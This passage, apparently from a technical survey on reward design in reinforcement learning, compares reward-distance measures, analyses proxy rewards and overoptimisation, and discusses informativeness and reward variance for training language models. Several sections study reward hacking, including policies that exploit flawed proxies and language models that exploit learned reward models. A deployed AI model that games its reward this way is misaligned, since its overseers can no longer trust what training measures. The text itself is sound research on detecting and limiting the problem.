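Mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two rewards, does depend on the gaps, but it can also mislead. Doubling every reward can produce a large error even though the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the opposite can also happen. Multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number gives two rewards that are almost identical by this measure but rank policies in opposite orders.

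Correlation is unaffected by the scale of a reward, but it is affected by potential shaping. Shaping changes the reward on almost every step, so two rewards with the same optimal policies can have a low step-by-step correlation.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which removes shaping before it compares the rewards. The first step converts each reward R to a canonical form:

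C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of one transition, and E averages over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently from fixed distributions. Suppose a designer adds a potential Φ whose average is m. The first term changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the other three change by γ(γm − Φ(s′)), −(γm − Φ(s)) and −γ(γm − m). The four changes sum to zero, so adding the potential does not change the canonical form.

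The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, a chosen collection of transitions such as those from an agent acting at random. The third step converts ρ to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

The five-state corridor from the first section shows the effect. The table compares three training rewards with the task reward, giving equal weight to the eight moves possible from states 0 to 3 and using γ = 0.9. (Moving left from state 0 leaves the agent there. The averages in the canonical form run over all five states, and moves out of the goal carry no task reward or bonus.)

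| Training reward | Plain correlation with task reward | EPIC distance | Best course from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward plus closeness as a potential | 0.41 | 0 | Finish |
| Task reward plus 0.2 × closeness bonus | 0.99 | 0.08 | Shuttle for ever |
| Task reward plus closeness bonus | 0.92 | 0.30 | Shuttle for ever |

Plain correlation ranks the harmless potential worst. EPIC puts the three rewards in a sensible order, but a reward with an EPIC distance of only 0.08 can still keep the agent from ever finishing. With γ = 0.99, a bonus with a distance of about 0.007 also prevents the agent from finishing.

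This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove, because that guarantee is loose. Let κ be a number such that, at any time step, no transition is more than κ times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as it is in the coverage distribution. In a finite environment with γ below 1, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward then has a regret of at most

16κ‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ),

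where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the task reward. At γ = 0.9, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 160. In the corridor, where the return cannot exceed 1, the bound excludes nothing at a distance of 0.08. It becomes informative only for very small distances, and only if the coverage distribution includes everything that both optimal policies do.

In experiments, EPIC was more useful than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for a simulated maze in which a point mass must get round a wall, and used random behaviour to measure each one's EPIC distance from the true reward. Two rewards had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and policies trained on them had returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to returns of −27 and −31. In a second maze with the wall moved, the first two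 rewards again led to far better policies than the other two. But the one with the larger distance now gave the better return of the pair (−5.0 against −6.3), so the experiments are weak evidence that EPIC can choose between two similar candidates.

### DARD and STARC

The averages in EPIC's canonical form combine states at random, so they include impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room in a single step. This lets EPIC compare rewards for environments with different dynamics. However, a learned reward model's training data contains no such transitions, so its scores for them may be arbitrary.

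Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, addressed this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It takes the next states in the averages from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s and S″ one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the remaining steps are the same as in EPIC. Only the last term can still pair states that do not follow each other, and these are usually close together.

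Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a simulated two-joint arm. A policy trained on a reward fitted to labelled steps had a return of 82, and one trained on a reward learned from preferences had a return of 33. Measured on random behaviour, EPIC wrongly placed the better reward farther from the task's reward (0.182 against 0.165), while DARD ordered the two correctly (0.050 against 0.064). The DARD distances differed only slightly despite the large difference in returns, so the size of the gap between distances is a poor guide to the difference in performance.

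DARD can be unreliable for dense robot rewards. If the time steps are short and the reward is smooth, as with a progress or distance score computed from every camera frame, all the transitions possible from a state have nearly the same reward. DARD then compares very small differences, and noise in the learned model can dominate the result.

Skalse and colleagues also objected that EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward, which can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return. The EPIC distance can also be positive between rewards that rank all policies identically. One reason is that, in some environments, changes to the reward other than shaping also preserve the ranking. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each gives the same average reward as 2 for one and 0 for the other.

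Their STARC measures (for Standardised Reward Comparison) remove both kinds of difference. One version replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γVᵖ(S′) − Vᵖ(s)],

where Vᵖ is the value of each state under a fixed policy p, such as acting at random, and S′ follows the environment's real transition probabilities. This is the amount by which taking a first improves on simply following p. The procedure then divides each result by its size, so that scale does not matter, and measures the distance between the two.

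A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss in task return. Suppose the learned reward rates policy A at least as highly as policy B. Switching from B to A then lowers the task return by at most a constant times the STARC distance, as a fraction of the range of returns under the task reward. For some such pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the distance.

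Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between regret and the distance between two rewards was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure that used the same norm as EPIC.

STARC distances are harder to use in large environments, where they must be estimated from samples. On the simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. A random reward scored 1.38 and the negated reward 1.71. These estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but putting 0.90 into the bound would give a meaningless result. Even exact distances need careful interpretation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that on a STARC scale from 0 to 1, almost all rewards are close to 0.5, so a distance of 0.5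 means roughly no relation to the task.

### Rewards at distance zero can teach at different speeds

EPIC, DARD and STARC all ignore potential shaping by design. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), which deals with samples that cover few of the possible transitions, also treats shaped and unshaped rewards as equivalent. Ignoring shaping is right for determining which policy is best, but it discards the difference between shaped and unshaped rewards, which designers of dense rewards care about most.

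In the corridor, two very different shaped rewards are both at distance 0 from the sparse task reward. One uses the optimal values as its potential and guides every move. The other has a potential that rises away from the goal, so it misleads the agent at first. The measures also don't depend on scale, so a reward and the same reward divided by 1,000 count as identical, although exploration bonuses and learning rates tuned for one may not work for the other.

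STARC's upper bound applies to partially trained policies. If the distance between the learned and task rewards is small, any update that doesn't lower the learned reward can lower the task reward only slightly. But the bound doesn't guarantee a minimum improvement per update, so a run may use its whole training budget and improve very little.

High ranking accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a policy will improve quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that even with a perfectly accurate reward model, a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly if the model gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

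### Training moves the policy away from the test data

All these measures describe agreement on a particular set of behaviour, so they can miss disagreement on behaviour that the agent only learns during training. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that equals the true reward everywhere in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and 0.00005 on expert behaviour, because neither policy often goes near that spot. But a policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30. The distance was 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which gets round the maze's wall and then wanders.

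This can also happen without deliberate design. The two poor rewards in the same maze came from adversarial training, which learns a reward and a policy together. Those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly, probably because they passed through states the original policies had avoided.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking using the correlation between the true reward and a proxy reward, the reward used in training in its place. A proxy is r-correlated if this correlation is r, with r above 0, over the states and actions that a base policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily according to the discount factor. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed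 is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. Autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the other cars waiting indefinitely.

A case with three possible outputs shows how high the correlation can be.

| Output | Probability under the starting policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
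| Poor | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

Under the starting policy, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.992. Among pairs of outputs from that policy with different true rewards, the proxy orders 99.8% correctly. But the policy that maximizes the proxy always produces the exploit and earns a true reward of 0, compared with 0.499 for the starting policy.

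How soon training finds the exploit depends partly on the exploit's initial probability. In a simple softmax policy like the one Shang and colleagues analyse, each output has its own score, which rises at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. At first, the good output's score therefore rises about 166 times as fast as the exploit's. They prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affect training up to a given time. However, the maximum probability their theorem allows shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may be harmful in a long one.

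### Limiting how far the policy moves

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that combines correlation with the policy's movement. Let J be a policy's average reward per visited state and action, with visits discounted as before, and let σ be the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. For any policy π that visits only states and actions the base policy can also visit,

ΔJ(true)/σ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [ΔJ(proxy)/σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

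where ΔJ is the gain over the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average, over what π visits, of how many times more often π visits it than the base policy does, minus 1.

In the three-output case, a policy that always produces the exploit has a χ² of 999. The penalty outweighs the proxy gain, and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.50, close to the true loss of 0.499. A policy that always produces the good output has a χ² of about 1, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.44, compared with a true gain of 0.501. The bound therefore favors the good output despite the exploit's high proxy reward, because it accounts for the distance moved.

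This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus σ(proxy)√(1 − r²) times √χ². Language model training normally penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities instead. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probability, so it grows slowly for outputs that were very rare under the old policy. Penalising differences in action probabilities can also fail when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of insulin treatment, slightly lower doses at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

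The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The penalised columns use the best penalty strength tested. "Visits" means a penalty on the states and actions visited.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
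| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward at the start, but without a penalty, every one led to a policy worse than the one training started from. The χ² penalty prevented this in all five tasks, though in the pandemic task it did not recover most of the possible improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to identify the best penalty strength, which a designer who lacks that reward cannot do. The formula for the strength needs r, and estimating r takes at least some true scores for the base policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

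### Overoptimisation curves

The three-output case can also show what happens during optimisation. Suppose the policy stays fixed and the designer uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the policy and selects the one with the highest proxy score. The average true reward is 0.999ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, which rises from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.99 at n = 10, then falls to 0.90 at n = 100 and 0.37 at n = 1,000.

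Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define the "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

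R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

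Larger proxy models and more data gave higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so the same value of d does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both.

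The gold score falls along part of the curve, so the errors in these reward models must be more harmful than independent, normally distributed noise. If the proxy were the gold reward plus such noise, and the gold reward were also normally distributed, the expected gold reward would rise by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each unit of proxy reward and would never fall. With equal variances, half of each apparent gain would be real. The actual errors may be more like the exploit above, where a large error affects a few outputs that optimisation then favours.

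Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the true reward under best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as n grows. Besides rising and then falling, the true reward may fall throughout, or fall first and then rise.

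A more substantial revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Their model treats gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N such draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses. Moving the policy further than log M justifies therefore adds no reliable gain.

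They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the law still has to be tested on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

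In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing with language models as judges. The judges compared pairs of new stories from the current policy, and a larger gold model rated the results on an Elo scale, which is computed from pairwise wins. With one judge trained to reason before its verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of the same judge, the policy's rating at that step was 542, although this judge agreed with the gold model on only 60% of a fixed set of human-written story pairs, compared with 83% for the trained judge. The policy with the trained judge was well ahead at its peak, so which judge looks better depends on when training stops.

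The gold models in these studies are themselves learned. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but those pairs were also written by people. The distribution shift that affects the judges' verdicts may therefore also affect the gold model's ratings of heavily optimised stories. Laidlaw and colleagues left the "trained on true reward" entry for their language model blank because, with enough optimisation, policies could exploit the large reward model that served as the true reward.

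## How the informativeness of a reward is measured

Because EPIC, DARD and STARC ignore potential shaping, they cannot distinguish a helpful potential from a misleading one. A designer who wants faster training needs a measure that can, and that also takes the agent into account. For example, a reward for turning right at a junction does not help an agent learn if it already turns right there or never reaches the junction. Informativeness is how much each update using a reward improves a given agent's current policy on the task.

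### Task performance after one update

Devidze and colleagues give a two-level definition of a candidate reward's informativeness. At the lower level, the learner uses the reward to update its policy once. At the upper level, a teacher scores the updated policy on the task, and that score is the reward's informativeness.

To compute the score, the teacher needs a target policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for the task. An action's advantage is how much the task return changes if the agent takes that action once and then returns to the target policy. If the target policy is optimal, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all other actions have a negative advantage. The teacher averages the advantages of the learner's actions over the states that the target policy visits.

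Used directly, this definition would require a policy update for every candidate reward. Devidze and colleagues avoid that by working out the result for one simple learner. Its policy is a table with a score for each action in each state, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and each update moves the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. By the chain rule, a small change in the reward affects task performance by the amount it alters the learner's new scores, multiplied by the effect of those scores on performance. Devidze and colleagues evaluate the effect on performance at the old policy instead of the new one, which is a good approximation if the update is small. The new policy then drops out of the formula. Apart from constants, the one-step form is

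I(R) = Σₛ d*(s) d(s) Σₐ π(a|s)² [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] [R(s, a) − R̄(s)].

Here d*(s) and d(s) are how often the target policy and the learner visit state s, and π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking action a there. A is the advantage for the task, R is the candidate reward, and the bars mark averages over the learner's choice of actions.

The learner's probability is squared because the learner receives feedback on an action only when it takes that action, and because a softmax policy is slow to change a probability that is already small. The bracket with A measures how much better the action is for the task than the learner's average choice. The bracket with R measures how much more reward the action gets than that average choice. Their product is positive if the action is above average on both measures or below average on both, and negative if it is above average on one and below on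 the other.

Suppose a state has two actions and the learner takes the better one with probability p. The inner sum is then 2p²(1 − p)² times the gap in advantage times the gap in reward. The factor 2p²(1 − p)² is 0.125 at p = 0.5, about 0.016 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, and about 0.0002 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. The same reward is therefore over 600 times as informative for a learner that chooses at random as for one that takes the better action 1% or 99% of the time.

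### What the one-step form leaves out

In the corridor, moving right has a higher task reward than moving left only in state 3, where the gap is 1. Adding the closeness bonus widens that gap to 1.5 and creates gaps of 0.25 to 0.5 in the other states. By the one-step criterion, the bonus makes the reward more informative for any learner that sometimes tries both directions, but the best policy under the combined reward never reaches the goal.

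This is because the one-step form counts only immediate rewards. An agent that looks one step ahead will finish from state 3, because finishing earns 2 and stepping back earns 0.5. The general form of the criterion replaces R with the discounted reward over h steps, assuming that the learner continues with its current policy. For a learner that moves at random and looks far ahead, stepping back from state 3 is worth about 2.98, while finishing is still worth 2. The term for state 3 then becomes negative, so the flaw shows up when h is large.

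Devidze and colleagues use the one-step form in practice because it takes less computation and leads to stronger reward signals. They use a separate constraint to rule out rewards like the closeness bonus. It requires that any action that does worse than the target policy under the task reward also does worse, by at least as much, under the designed reward. If the target policy is optimal for the task, every policy that is optimal for the designed reward is then also optimal for the task.

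The criterion also depends on scale. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its score by 10, so the criterion can only compare rewards within a fixed range. And because it weights each state by d*(s), states that the target policy never visits don't affect the score. For example, the Mirage reward is too high near one out-of-the-way spot in a maze, but this error would barely lower its score.

Devidze and colleagues prove that the criterion can lead to fast learning when rewards are limited to a fixed range. Their learner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random. The teacher redesigns the reward after every policy update. In the worst case, each redesign eliminates only the worst remaining action in each state, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. This is much faster than learning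 from a sparse reward, but the teacher already knows the advantage of every action in every state.

### Two navigation tasks

Devidze and colleagues tested the criterion on two small tasks in which the only task reward is 10 for reaching the goal. In the first, the agent crosses a grid of four rooms, and 5% of its moves are replaced by different ones. In the second, it walks along a chain, picks up a key and continues to the goal, with a 10% chance of a random action. Both tasks use γ = 0.95 and episodes of at most 30 steps. They trained the agent with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, using a tabular policy.

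The experiments compared four rewards: the task reward, a reward that only satisfied the constraint on optimal policies, a reward designed once with an older criterion that ignores the learner, and a reward redesigned during training with the new criterion. The designed rewards had to be simple. In the grid, for example, all cells in a 3-by-3 block had the same reward for a given action.

The adaptive reward led to the fastest learning in both tasks, averaged over 40 runs in the grid and 30 in the chain. Its lead was larger for a group of five learners with different bad habits, because a reward designed once can't correct each learner's particular mistakes. These learners had a 50% chance of choosing a wrong action at the openings between rooms in the grid, and a 70% chance in various states of the chain.

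However, the reward did not have to be updated often as the learner changed. The main experiments redesigned it every five episodes, but redesigning it every 100 or 1,000 episodes made the results less variable without affecting overall performance. All of this is evidence about learning speed, because the constraint on the reward was meant to keep the best policy the same.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) gives exact Q-learning times on a 49-cell version of the four rooms for rewards scored by the older criterion. This criterion measures the right action's lead over the others at horizons of 1 to 32 steps, and penalises a reward wherever that lead is smaller than under the task reward. The best possible score is 0. The last two columns show how many episodes it took to reach 25% and 95% of the best expected task reward, averaged over 40 runs.

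| Reward | States with a non-zero reward | Informativeness | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made bonuses at five states | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | Not reached |
| Optimised rewards at the same five states | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 14,252 |
| Optimised rewards at three states, chosen automatically | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 1,514 |
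| Hand-made bonuses turned into a potential | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 146 |
| Optimised rewards at five states, chosen automatically | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 822 |
| Optimised rewards at all states | 49 | 0.000 | 9 | 90 |
| Optimal values as a potential | 49 | 0.000 | 3 | 15 |

The three rewards that train fastest are all dense, so density matters here. But three rewards have exactly six non-zero states each, and training reaches 95% after 822 episodes with one, after 14,252 with another, and never with the third. Informativeness ranks these three correctly, and it also explains why four well-chosen states did better than six poorly chosen ones.

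The hand-made bonuses gave +1 for a correct action and −1 for the others at places such as the openings between rooms. They scored as more informative than the task reward and got the agent to 25% sooner, but it never reached 75%, because the best policy under the bonuses is a bad one for the task. A high score therefore does not guarantee a good policy. Devidze also solved the task with these bonuses and used the resulting state values as a potential added to the task reward. The agent then learned about 140 times faster and reached 95% in 146 episodes, even though the potential came from the same flawed bonuses. This is consistent with the guarantee of Ng and colleagues.

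### Reward variance

All these scores require a nearly optimal policy for the task, which designers of language models don't have. Razin and colleagues study a quantity that needs only the reward model and some outputs from the current policy. For a given prompt, reward variance is

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − r̄)²],

where y is an output drawn from the policy and r̄ is the average reward of such outputs. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn outputs. Variance is therefore low when the outputs that the policy is likely to produce all get nearly the same reward. Ranking accuracy, by contrast, depends only on the order of the rewards.

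Suppose a policy produces three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the true reward rises from the first to the third. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores under the policy is about 0.000027. A model that scores them 0, 1 and 0.9 ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly, and its variance is about 0.249.

For the simple softmax policy from the previous section, an output's score rises in proportion to both its probability and how far its reward exceeds the average. If all the likely outputs get about the same reward, their scores hardly change. The scores of unlikely outputs also hardly change, because their probabilities are small, so the gradient vanishes when reward variance is low.

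The table extends the example to five reward models, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The last column shows the rate at which the policy's average true reward begins to rise. For a single decision like this one, this rate is the sum that Devidze and colleagues use, with the true reward in place of the advantage.

| Rewards for the three outputs | Pairs in the right order | Variance | Initial rise in true reward |
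|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.000027 | 0.0006 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.067 | 0.031 |
| 0, 0.01, 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0098 | 0.0007 |
| 0, 1, 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.249 | 0.061 |
| 1, 0, 0.1 | 1 of 3 | 0.249 | −0.061 |

The inaccurate model 0, 1, 0.9 gives the fastest improvement, about 100 times as fast as the model 0.50, 0.51, 0.52. But if training continued long enough, the policy would settle on the second output, with a true reward of 0.5, while any of the three accurate models would eventually lead it to the third output, with a true reward of 1. Which model produces the better policy therefore depends on the training budget.

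The last row reverses the rewards of the fourth. Its variance is the same, but the policy gets worse as fast as it improved in the fourth row, so high variance allows fast movement in either direction. Low variance guarantees slow progress because the initial rise can never exceed the product of the standard deviations of the two rewards.

### Why rewards need a common scale

The first two rows of the table describe the same reward model on different scales. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward and multiplying by 50 turns 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 into 0, 0.5, 1. This raises the variance by a factor of 50², or 2,500, without adding any information to the model. Scale also accounts for most of the difference between the two models in the original example. When both cover the range from 0 to 1, their variances are 0.067 and 0.249, and the initial rise differs only by a factor of two.

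Variance can also stay low after rescaling. Suppose three outputs receive rewards of 0, 0.01 and 1, and the policy produces the third only once in a hundred attempts. The rewards cover the full range, but the two likely outputs receive nearly the same reward, so the model provides little help at the start even though it ranks all three correctly.

Multiplying every reward by a large number does not reliably fix low reward variance. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of outputs, and when variance is low, noise can dominate that estimate. Scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling did not change their results. They suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between good and bad outputs, or sampling more outputs per prompt, but leave open how best to raise the variance.

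### A lower bound on learning time

A small gradient at the start doesn't by itself prove that learning will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues show that it can't, since the higher derivatives of the training objective are also small when variance is low. Let V be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by an amount g, training must last at least

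t ≥ C × V^(−1/3).

The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward used in training. The factor C depends on g, on the strength of the KL penalty, on the maximum output length, and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. With C fixed, dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. The two reward models in the original example differ in variance by a factor of about 9,200, so their bounds differ by a factor of about 21. The dependence is steeper for the simple softmax policy, where a variance of 1/T² in the proof leads to a learning time that grows in proportion to T.

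The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small updates. The network's sensitivity could grow during training, which would weaken the bound. The theorem also gives only a lower bound, so a reward with high variance may still train the policy slowly.

A companion theorem shows that, for any simple softmax starting policy, some almost entirely inaccurate reward model trains the policy quickly, even though a perfectly accurate one can be arbitrarily slow. With 1,000 possible outputs, the inaccurate model could order as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. It gives a reward of 1 to one good output and almost nothing to the rest, which it ranks in the wrong order. Training time is proportional to 1 divided by the good output's initial probability, so training is fast only if the starting policy already produces that output now and then.

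The theorem doesn't imply that accurate models are bad teachers. At almost any level of accuracy, some models teach fast and others slowly.

### An experiment with a language model

To test these results, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on pairs of outputs labelled by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, for which the pairs came from the policy itself. For the remaining prompts, the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the ground truth reward so that it ranked outputs the same way but gave them closer scores. They put all rewards on a common scale.

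| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

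The policy was trained three times on each reward, for six passes through the prompts. After the first pass, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the policy's gain in ground truth reward was 0.834. The correlation with this gain was −0.283 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs and −0.507 for accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. The average of variance and overall accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940. Variance correlated more strongly with the gain in the reward used for training (0.982) than with the gain in ground truth reward.

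In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned models raised the ground truth reward more than training on the ground truth itself. The ground truth had a lower variance than any of the five trained models.

These correlations come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on the compressed model, which nobody would build in practice. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs have a correlation of 0.999, so those five alone can't show which of the two properties matters.

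The rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report fit only one ordering of the six models after the first pass. The model trained with 50% of the policy's outputs came first, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the compressed ground truth, and finally the model with 0%. The model with the highest variance came third. The compressed ground truth, which is perfectly accurate, did worse than four of the inaccurate models but better than the one with the lowest accuracy on the policy's outputs.

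The advantage of the learned reward models was also temporary. With longer training, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall because of reward hacking. More accurate reward models typically reached a given ground truth reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. For a designer who can train for longer, this may matter more than fast early improvement.

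Razin and colleagues found similar patterns with a smaller policy, with a different model as the ground truth, and with different data to prepare the starting policy. The patterns are therefore less likely to be specific to one setup, although the ground truth was always a learned model.

### The same reward with different learners

The variance of the reward depends on the policy, so a good reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another. Suppose outputs X and Y are both good, and a reward model gives 1 to X and −1 to everything else. The variance is 0.36 if the policy produces X 10% of the time, but about 0.000004 if it produces X once in a million attempts. A reward model that rewards only Y would suit a policy that often produces Y. Razin and colleagues prove that, with two such reward models, one group of starting policies can improve quickly under the first and arbitrarily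 slowly under the second, while another group does the reverse, even when all the policies start with the same average true reward.

The training method also matters. Best-of-n sampling only selects the output with the highest reward, so the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't affect it. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, however low its variance. The compressed ground truth, which makes policy gradient training slow, would work as well as the ground truth itself with best-of-n sampling.

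They also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The most accurate reward model did not always lead to the highest ground truth reward, and the best one differed between starting policies, so a single leaderboard can't identify the best reward model for every policy.

In the same experiment, RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy on the benchmark but the highest variance for every starting policy. It also produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these did not carry over to a higher ground truth reward. A designer can estimate variance before training by scoring a few outputs per prompt, without labels. Estimating accuracy requires some labels for the policy's own outputs, and both estimates go out of date as the policy changes.

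## Rewards made from distances between learned embeddings

Designers of language models usually train a reward model on labelled comparisons, but someone training a robot may have only the robot's camera and a picture or description of the finished task. A pretrained vision model can turn these into a dense reward. It maps each image to an embedding, a vector of often several hundred numbers, and the robot earns more reward the closer the embedding of its current view is to that of the goal.

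### From an embedding to a reward

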